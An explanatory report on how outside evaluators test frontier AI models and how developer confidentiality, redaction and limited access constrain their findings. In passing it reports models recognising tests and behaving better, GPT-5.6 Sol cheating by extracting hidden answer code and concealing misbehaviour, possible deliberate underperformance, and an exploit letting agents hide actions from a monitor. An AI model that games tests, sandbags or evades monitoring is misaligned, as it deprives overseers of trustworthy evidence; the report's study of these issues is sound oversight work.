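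In a survey answer recorded by Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic said that evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Its terms now depend on the evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that the company is developing. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. METR is in the highest tier and doesn't need approval, although Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

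In a Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind said that it publishes its own summary of evaluators' findings and has the final say over the content. It did not select any of the options under which evaluators publish for themselves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did not name its outside testers individually. The company's own experts reviewed the testers' data, rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

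Meta listed its outside testers in the 2026 survey but gave no answer about publication. xAI answered in 2025 that evaluators could publish after review or possible redaction, but it did not name them, so outsiders could not ask them whether they agreed with the company.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* contains the closest thing to public terms for Google and Meta. METR let both companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, but they could not veto the report.

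The 2026 survey also offered an option under which a developer commits in advance to reproduce an evaluator's own report in full, without redactions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not select it.

### METR's own confidentiality rules

Evaluators' internal rules can also restrict what their staff say in public. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and applies them to its funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as to models. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved in a project may know about it.

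When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

METR's staff may comment on developers using only public information. They can repeat a specific finding, such as that one lab's model did better than another's on general autonomy tasks. Outside official communications, they should not make sweeping claims, such as that no lab has anything close to a certain capability.

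METR also warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something. If they denied having access whenever they had none, a refusal to comment would reveal that they had it. Other slips on METR's list include putting sensitive names in calendar entries, which can appear on meeting-room displays, and making forecasts on public prediction markets about subjects on which staff may have inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

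An early policy from Apollo Research had three levels: public, private and secret. Every new project started as secret. Apollo also aimed to hide developers' identities from some of its engineers, who would see only a label such as "model 1".

Such rules probably let evaluators see more, because they make it safer for a developer to share information. They also remove informal ways for a worrying finding to reach the public. A METR researcher who thought a model was dangerous could not hint at it in an interview, and most colleagues could not check the evidence. The public has to rely on METR's official report, which the developer may have the right to block.

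### Why developers want secrecy

OpenAI says it uses NDAs so that it can share non-public information that assessors need. METR largely accepts this reasoning. It wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol post that it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks.

Some of those details are trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. By default, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR's embedded team. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. That concern is reasonable because a few organisations test the models of most leading developers. Reuters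 reports that one proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Publishing other details could help someone cause harm. In their review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. Publishing the exploit before OpenAI had fixed it could have helped an attacker, or an AI agent with access to the report, evade the system. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. If such a flaw is kept secret, the public has to rely on the company's account of the repair.

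The access is also a security risk. Some evaluators use versions of the model that don't refuse requests, so a stolen login could give a criminal a far more useful tool than the public model. OpenAI requires strict security for this kind of access. During the monitoring review, the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left its premises.

These are good reasons to withhold a training method, a working exploit or a recipe for a pathogen, but much weaker reasons to withhold the statement that an evaluator believes a model has reached High. A competitor might learn from that statement that the capability is achievable or that a launch is near, but not how to build the model.

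Readers can't judge a conclusion without evidence, and the evidence may include real secrets. A person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that standards for evaluation reports require details of the model, tools, safeguards, budget and methods used, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". An evaluator that disputed a threshold determination would need many of those details to persuade a sceptical reader, and the developer could plausibly claim that some were confidential.

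## Developer review before publication

OpenAI could use its right to approve an evaluator's text to check quickly for leaked secrets or to control the conclusion. The most detailed public account of how OpenAI has used this right comes from METR, which published a "note on independence" with its reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026).

### METR's notes on independence

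METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report opens with the same notice of OpenAI's review and approval as its GPT-5.6 Sol post. In footnotes to both, METR describes the informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

METR also reports in both footnotes that it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and made no other changes it considered problematic. But because of OpenAI's legal right, METR asks readers not to treat either evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

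In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called for third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and access commitments. In the later Codex-Max footnote, it nevertheless sees an advantage in the looser arrangement, which lets both sides try out the mechanics of an evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

The GPT-5.6 Sol footnote has two small changes. METR no longer called the work a pilot, and it replaced one other word. In November, METR could freely publish parts that depended only on *access* that was now public, and in June, parts that depended only on *information* that was now public. This may be only a wording edit, but it could change what METR could freely publish. If METR tests a model before release and the model then becomes available to everyone, the test depended only on access that the public now has, but the score is not public information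 until someone publishes it.

An informal understanding gives METR some protection, because OpenAI would presumably not want a public quarrel with its best-known evaluator. But METR could not enforce it, and the people who agreed to it may leave. Communications staff were also involved, which is odd for a review meant only to catch secrets, since their job is to protect the company's reputation. They may only have been coordinating METR's post with the launch.

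The bigger problem is that these reports never seriously tested the understanding. METR found that models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose serious risks by automating AI research or by surviving and spreading on their own. It found much the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. All three conclusions suited OpenAI, so the notes are good evidence that the company leaves favourable conclusions alone but provide little evidence of how it would handle an unfavourable one.

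OpenAI's legal right also covered the most important part of the Codex-Max report, METR's conclusion that another six months of development on the existing trend would pose little risk. METR based this conclusion partly on its measurement of the model's time horizon, which was about 2 hours 40 minutes. A time horizon is the length of software task, timed by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI probably could not have blocked that measurement, because METR could have repeated it on the released model. But METR also relied on the model's reasoning traces and on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified. If METR had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same material, OpenAI could have let it publish the measurement but blocked the warning.

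### What METR redacted from the GPT-5 report

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in the GPT-5 report in a reply to a reader on the forum LessWrong. METR had taken out:

- further details and specific language about the "assurance checklist", a list of questions that METR had put to OpenAI;
- some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before it published.

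Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

There is no particular reason to doubt him, but the redactions affected evidence that mattered to METR. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A sceptical reader would want to check both, because a low score is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability.

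The exact wording of a developer's answers can matter. By November, METR was publishing a table that summarised OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to one entry, there was no known evidence that would "directly contradict" METR's core results. That wording doesn't rule out evidence that contradicted the results indirectly or only cast doubt on them. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI chose the word "directly" or METR added it when summarising. METR, which had seen the full answers, believed its summary was accurate.

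Another entry in the table doesn't disclose what OpenAI told METR. To judge the risk of future models, METR extrapolated from past progress to a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The projection allowed for OpenAI having had a similarly capable model in-house for 60 days before the release, a figure METR chose before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later supplied confidential information that made METR more confident in a cautious ceiling of 20 hours. The table records only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions". Readers can follow the reasoning behind the projection, but they have to trust METR about why the 20-hour ceiling was high enough.

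The redacted context about the GPT-5 interim report might have helped outsiders judge whether the developer's review weakened the report. Ideally, they would compare the text before and after the review. Sato's assurance about tone is a substitute for that comparison. METR can make the comparison itself, and its reputation would suffer badly if someone later showed that the assurance was false.

These reviews were also quick. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the Codex-Max report on 14 November and published on 19 November, which left at most five days for comments and changes. Speed helps the public, because a warning is most useful around the time of release, but it leaves an evaluator little time to argue about a redaction. An evaluator that receives an unreasonable request the day before a launch can either accept it or publish after most people have stopped paying attention.

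### The final say over system cards

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about outside testing of its reasoning model o3. OpenAI replied that when its system cards cover outside findings, it publishes excerpts agreed with the evaluator, but that it has "the final say for what content goes in System Cards". In some cases it writes its own summary of the findings, which it shows to the evaluator before release.

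The evaluator can catch errors when it is shown the summary, but it cannot require a correction. If it thinks the summary is too favourable, it can object in its own report, but that report also needs OpenAI's approval if the objection relies on results from before the release. If OpenAI refuses, the evaluator may be unable to change the summary or explain what is wrong with it.

Control over the card does not necessarily make it less accurate, because a developer knows its own products well and some of its edits will be improvements. When a reader pointed out that METR's GPT-5 report should have specified which version METR had tested (gpt-5-thinking), Sato agreed and noted that OpenAI's system card was clearer on the point.

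Two other developers answered the same round of the survey. xAI reported that it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question, so it skipped the question about publication. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI selected four arrangements. Under the most permissive terms, evaluators could publish without approval after release, and the company had committed in advance to reproducing an independent report without redactions. Under the most restrictive, Zhipu would publish the report itself after reviewing and possibly redacting it. The survey allowed several answers because terms can differ between evaluators, so Zhipu's selections do not strictly contradict each other. But Zhipu declined to name its evaluators, and when asked about tests it had already commissioned, it wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share the model with them. Its answers are therefore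 weak evidence that any evaluator has worked under the more permissive terms.

### Blocking and softening

A developer that dislikes a finding might refuse to let the evaluator publish it. Or the evaluator might publish a milder version, because the developer asked for changes or the evaluator expected it to object. Blocking and softening mislead the public in different ways.

Suppose developers declare 1,000 models to be below a danger threshold, but 200 of them have crossed it. An outside evaluator tests all 1,000. It correctly reports a crossing for 80% of the 200 models that have crossed (160 models) and mistakenly reports one for 10% of the other 800 (80 models).

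If the evaluator publishes everything honestly, it reports "not crossed" for 760 models, of which 40 have crossed. A reader who sees that report should lower their estimate of the chance of a crossing from 20% to 40/760, or 5.3%. A reader who sees a "crossed" report should raise it to 160/240, or 66.7%.

If the evaluator softens half of its contrary findings into agreement with the developer, another 120 models get a reassuring report, and 80 of them have crossed. The chance that a model reported as "not crossed" has actually crossed is then 120/880, or 13.6%. A reader who doesn't know about the softening will still assume 5.3%. If the evaluator softened every contrary finding, the chance would be 20%, the same as before any report.

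To see the effect of blocking, suppose instead that the evaluator tests a random half of the models and that developers block every report of a crossing. The public then hears nothing about the 500 untested models, of which 100 have crossed, or about the 120 models reported to have crossed, of which 80 actually have. A model the public hears nothing about therefore has a 180/620, or 29%, chance of having crossed.

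| What the public sees | Models | Models that have crossed | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crossed", with honest publication | 240 | 160 | 66.7% |
| "Not crossed", with honest publication | 760 | 40 | 5.3% |
| "Not crossed", with half of contrary findings softened | 880 | 120 | 13.6% |
| Nothing, with contrary findings blocked and half of models tested | 620 | 180 | 29.0% |

Blocking leaves the reassuring reports as trustworthy as before. The evaluator publishes "not crossed" for fewer models, but the chance that one of those models has crossed is still 5.3%. The harm is that readers see no report where they would have seen a warning. A warning implies a 66.7% chance of a crossing, while a missing report implies 29% and would alarm few people. Softening makes the published reports themselves less trustworthy, and readers cannot tell which ones were softened.

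Blocking publication also helps a developer most when outsiders don't know which models evaluators have tested. If everyone knew that the evaluator had tested every model, silence would raise outsiders' estimate to 66.7%, the same as a published warning would. If the evaluator tested only a tenth of the models, their estimate after silence would be about 21%, close to where it started. A public record of each evaluation when it begins would therefore reveal much of what a developer hid by blocking the result, even if the evaluator could never publish its findings. Confidentiality clauses that cover the existence of an evaluation prevent such a record.

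The numbers are calculated as if softening affected correct and mistaken warnings equally, which is unfair to a developer that reviews a report in good faith. OpenAI might know, for instance, that a bug had inflated a score. Suppose its comments led the evaluator to withdraw half of its 80 false alarms and none of its correct warnings. A published "crossed" would then mean an 80% chance that the threshold had been crossed, instead of 66.7%, and a published "not crossed" would mean a 5% chance. Review can therefore improve an evaluation. But readers may be unable to tell a correction from a softening in the final text, and the developer has a reason to look harder for mistakes in a finding it dislikes.

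METR states in its notes that it changed no conclusions or tone in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is true, OpenAI's reviewers did not soften those reports. Sato gives a similar assurance about GPT-5. An evaluator could still have chosen gentler words before sending the draft. The notes also cannot rule out that a developer blocked other reports, because a blocked report is never published.

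### Redaction without a veto

Some newer agreements let a developer remove confidential evidence but not the conclusion. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. METR had just proposed that developers commit to timely publication and transparency about redactions.

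METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic is an example of such terms applied to very sensitive material. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

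According to METR's statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR could in return freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR added a table of important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe clearly without revealing the secret.

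Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The public version summarizes the data METR saw instead of describing it in detail, and it omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters because a shortage of computing power or data could stop research from accelerating further. METR could tell the public that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months and that it was not confident in this assessment, but readers cannot examine the reasons for either statement.

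Readers can examine an argument based on benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, its models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR's statement, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. This is less clear-cut than the blogger's reading, which is that METR is implying it made only the case it was allowed to make and that the hidden case is stronger. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached a somewhat different conclusion, so publishing the evidence would have been especially valuable here. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

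A redaction can also affect a conclusion without deleting it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The published version kept the estimate "about twice as fast," but a more precise one might have told readers more about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its thresholds. Still, the published version was enough for Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, to write that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety framework, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

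Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would have exposed commercially sensitive information and shown other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about.

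The roadmap argument is serious, and it applies more strongly to this report than to an ordinary capability test, because a list of the techniques that doubled a company's rate of progress would be useful to any competitor. But a developer could make the same argument about almost any detailed evidence on AI research, and Anthropic had other interests, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. No public evidence suggests that it used the redactions to hide bad news. Thezvi suggests that Congress obtain the full report. This would let someone other than Anthropic and METR judge, without revealing the techniques to competitors, whether the redactions were necessary.

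This report was an imperfect test of how Anthropic treats an unwelcome conclusion, because McCandlish largely agreed with its conclusion and investors might regard faster progress as good news. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a better test. METR published its finding that the company's argument was inadequate, and released both the original and an updated version of the review, with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers can therefore check whether METR's criticism became milder between the two versions. They cannot see changes that METR made before the original, but they can still check more than they can with the OpenAI reports.

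For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts of its report both with and without the redactions, so METR could see what Anthropic had removed. An evaluator needs both versions to judge whether the public one gives a fair impression of the full report.

Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI also restricts how Apollo can use conversations its staff have while working inside the company. Thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on an employee's offhand or mistaken remark. But an employee may be the only source for something undocumented, such as a safety concern that a manager dismissed, and OpenAI could keep that out of the report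 by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### Time limits in drug trials

Medical researchers have long dealt with sponsors who want control over publication. Drug companies pay doctors and universities to run trials, and the terms may give the company a say over the resulting article. In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues compared the protocols of industry trials in Copenhagen with the articles that followed. Many of the protocols gave the sponsor ownership of the data or a right to approve the manuscript. The articles did not mention these constraints, so doctors who relied on them could not take the sponsor's power into account.

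METR's notes avoid that failure by disclosing the approval at the top of the page, but the developer still has the right to approve publication. Many universities have dealt with this problem by agreeing only to a timed review. The sponsor has a fixed period, often a month or two, to comment on the manuscript, ask the researchers to remove its confidential information and perhaps apply for a patent. After that, the researchers can publish even if the sponsor dislikes the result. In AI evaluation, this would be called a notice right rather than an approval right.

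A time limit would prevent a developer from blocking a report by never answering, which OpenAI's published clause appears to allow. It would do less to keep findings from being softened, because the sponsor still comments on the draft and the researchers may still want its next grant. It would also need a narrower definition of confidential information than the one OpenAI has published. University agreements generally don't let a sponsor remove the trial's results, but OpenAI's definition includes the evaluator's own work product. A developer with the right to remove confidential information could therefore remove the findings, and the deadline would protect very little.

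The review would also have to be shorter. A month's delay is tolerable for most drug trials, which take years. But METR's whole evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, and a month-long review would have delayed any warning until well after the launch. OpenAI had five days with METR's draft, which suggests that a developer can review a report in much less than a month.

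## Which model is tested, for how long and with what information

Even an evaluator that can publish whatever it likes depends on what the developer lets it examine. Developers decide which version of a model an evaluator tests, how long it has, how far it can look inside the model, and what it learns about the model's training and use. An evaluator that had four days with an unfinished model and saw only its final answers might truthfully report that it found nothing dangerous, but readers would learn little about the model that people later used.

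### Unfinished models and models without refusals

Developers may keep training a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator may test something different from the product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outside evaluators of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. An evaluator with only an early checkpoint would have had trouble disputing a determination about the finished model. If the checkpoint fails at a cyberattack, the finished model may since have learned the missing skill. The finished model can probably still carry out an attack that the checkpoint managed, but the developer can reply that later training changed the result, and the evaluator can't check.

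Some findings carry over from one version of a model to another. To check its score for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read many failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint to see whether the model had failed or the task was broken. It then excluded seven problematic tasks, which raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes but did not change METR's view of the risk. The earlier checkpoint was good enough for this because METR was looking for flaws in its own tasks.

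A model's refusals can hide what it is capable of. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends giving evaluators a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for the public. Evaluators should also be able to turn the other safeguards on and off. OpenAI's High threshold concerns capability, so a test of a public version that refuses every question about pathogens can't establish that the model is below High. A test of the helpful-only version can reveal what the model can do, but not whether an ordinary user could get the public version to help.

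The result also depends on the token budget and on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when the harness condensed earlier work while keeping the important parts. OpenAI also cites a UK AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A low score from a small budget or a poor harness is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer and an evaluator who test the same checkpoint with different budgets or harnesses could both report their results accurately and still disagree about whether it crossed a threshold.

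### How long evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews published evaluation reports and sets out a range of access windows, from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. It found no developer that appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

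The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign. Under the code, at least that long is appropriate for the majority of serious risks and evaluation methods. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen quotes similar wording from the evaluation standard AEF-1, under which 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

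In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before release. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" for o3. Since the next option was "more than three weeks", the evaluator with the longest access had at most about 15 business days, and others may have had fewer. Zhipu AI, which had not named its evaluators, chose "more than three weeks".

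UK AISI has described what it can do in windows of different lengths. In its first year or so of testing, it was piloting three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- If they suggest a worrying increase in ability, UK AISI spends one to two weeks on manual work, such as developing new attacks and looking closely at individual successes and failures.
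- If that work also raises concerns, or the model is much more capable than earlier ones, specialists spend several weeks on an in-depth assessment, which may include studies of how much the model helps people.

A one-week window might give UK AISI enough time to find a reason for further testing, but not enough to do that testing. In a short window, an evaluator whose first tests find nothing can finish on time, but one that finds something alarming runs out of time before it can check whether the result is real. It may then have to publish a cautious statement that the developer can easily dismiss.

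Evaluators can save time by preparing in advance. UK AISI designs its tests, writes draft reports and gets them approved before it receives a model. But it cannot prepare for behaviour it has never seen. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt existing ones or repeat tests that went wrong.

In early 2026, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it wanted to take a significant amount of time to develop, according to a passage in the model's system card quoted by miclchen. This was probably better for readers than a hurried judgement, but Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

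Some broader studies in 2026 had longer windows. METR carried out the assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report* between 16 February and 16 March, about 20 business days, and its later study of research at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. Neither was a test of a single model before launch. When METR did run such a test, on GPT-5.6 Sol, it listed the versions and documents it received from OpenAI but not how long it had them. Without that information, readers can't tell how long an evaluator searched before reporting that it found nothing.

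### Query limits and logging

Most outside evaluators have black-box access, which means they send the model prompts and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access exposes the model's internal workings, including its activations, the values it computes while producing an answer. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

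An evaluator with black-box access needs many queries to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator that asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the behaviour, and it needs about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. It would need that many attempts for every question it cares about, while a criminal with many accounts could keep trying after release.

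Grey-box access can reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token before choosing one, and an evaluator that can see those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer without querying the model until it appears. This is less useful when a dangerous answer could be worded in thousands of ways, but it lets an evaluator learn more when the testing period is short or queries are limited.

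OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators of o3 had higher query limits than paying customers but still faced explicit caps. The deepest access it reported was to a helpful-only model with no filters. It did not select the survey options for unrestricted fine-tuning or direct access to activations or weights. Zhipu reported that it set no query limits and provided a model with its filters switched off.

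A developer can also learn a lot from logs of an evaluator's queries. The logs may contain the test questions, which the developer could train on or use to predict future scores, as critics feared with FrontierMath. They also show which concerns the evaluator is investigating, so the developer can prepare a response before seeing a draft. UK AISI has suggested guarantees that developers will not log queries. In 2025, OpenAI offered, on request, to keep no data where technically feasible, but warned that this isn't always possible for new models. Zhipu said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep records.

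But logs also help a developer notice if someone is using a stolen login. The two sides could probably agree to let only a security team see the logs, though the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to keep that team separate from the people training the model.

### Apollo's case for looking inside the model

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that black-box tests for deception are becoming unreliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than in ordinary use.

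According to OpenAI, Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the company to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered the questions correctly. But when Apollo read the chain of thought, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of samples that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. If Apollo had seen only the answers, it could not have reported this reason to doubt the good result.

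Reading a model's chain of thought does not reveal whether suspecting a test changes its behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo tested this on o3 by editing the model's reasoning. Removing passages in which o3 suspected a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. To run this experiment, an evaluator must be able to edit the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't allow.

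A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found unspoken signs of test awareness in the activations of its model Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. Using a newer technique that translates activations into text, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time even though the model had never mentioned a test.

Apollo Research asks for access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, activations and models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and Apollo wants developers that can do this to give outside evaluators an equivalent tool. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get any form of access that a developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

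Apollo would benefit from these changes, since it specialises in testing for deception, but much of its evidence comes from the developers' own experiments. Anthropic's figures also call for caution, because the methods for reading activations are new and outsiders don't know how often they detect awareness that isn't there. An evaluator with only black-box access can't check Anthropic's 6.5% figure. Deeper access would let an outsider repeat the developer's analysis and disagree with it, though it would not by itself settle whether a model is deceptive.

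GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to evade detection. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

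### Developer assurances

No test of a model can reveal everything an evaluator needs to know about how the company trained it and uses it. For the rest, evaluators often rely on developer assurances, which are company statements they can't verify. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI stated | What METR could check |
|---|---|---|
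| Training had not made the test results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | METR read the model's reasoning and found no evidence of deliberate underperformance |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming or tampering | Its abilities were in line with the increase in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR's score fitted its own long-term trend |
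| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | METR tried two other harnesses, and both seemed to do worse |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions | METR could not observe this by testing the model |

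METR's time-horizon measurement (95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) depends little on these statements, and someone with the same tasks could repeat it.

The assurances matter when METR infers the model's abilities from its score. If OpenAI had trained the model to hide its abilities, the score would be too low. METR's check of the model's reasoning gives some protection against this, but METR called that evidence weak. The check also depends partly on the statement that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR also compared its result with other benchmark scores, but OpenAI had supplied some of them.

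METR's conclusion about the following six months depends even more on OpenAI. If OpenAI had withheld a tool that made the model's time horizon 50% longer, and the same increase applied to METR's worst-case projection of 13 hours 25 minutes, the projection would rise to just over METR's 20-hour ceiling, a level METR considered too low for the catastrophes it was studying. METR's safety margin would be gone, though this wouldn't prove the model dangerous, since METR didn't claim that danger begins at 20 hours.

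METR also made its conclusion conditional on OpenAI having no major algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. OpenAI was much better placed than METR to know whether either was coming. METR hoped to work with developers on detecting such changes in future.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's own measurement was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

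- With cheating counted as failure, its usual method, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- With cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours.
- With the cheating attempts left out, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It therefore based its conclusion that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level on the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That inference is reasonable, and METR was open about its basis. But the conclusion was only partly independent, because OpenAI had provided some of the main evidence. If METR had suspected that the model did reach Critical, its measurements would have been too uncertain to prove it.

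More information can also make an evaluator more critical. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about its risk report. METR still concluded that the report's argument was inadequate, and it tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

A developer could replace some of its assurances with documents. Charnock and colleagues treat simple statements about internal tests as the minimum level of disclosure. A fuller level includes the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the fullest includes complete internal reports and transcripts. An evaluator with transcripts could discover, for instance, that the developer had scored a correct but unusual attack as a failure. Transcripts would be less useful for showing that the developer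 had left nothing out, because an evaluator who sees only what the developer selects can't know what else exists. This is one argument for embedding evaluators inside the company.

### Ending access early

An evaluator usually reaches an unreleased model through the developer's own servers, so the developer can cut off access in moments. The contract may limit when the developer can do this, but none of OpenAI's three published excerpts is about termination.

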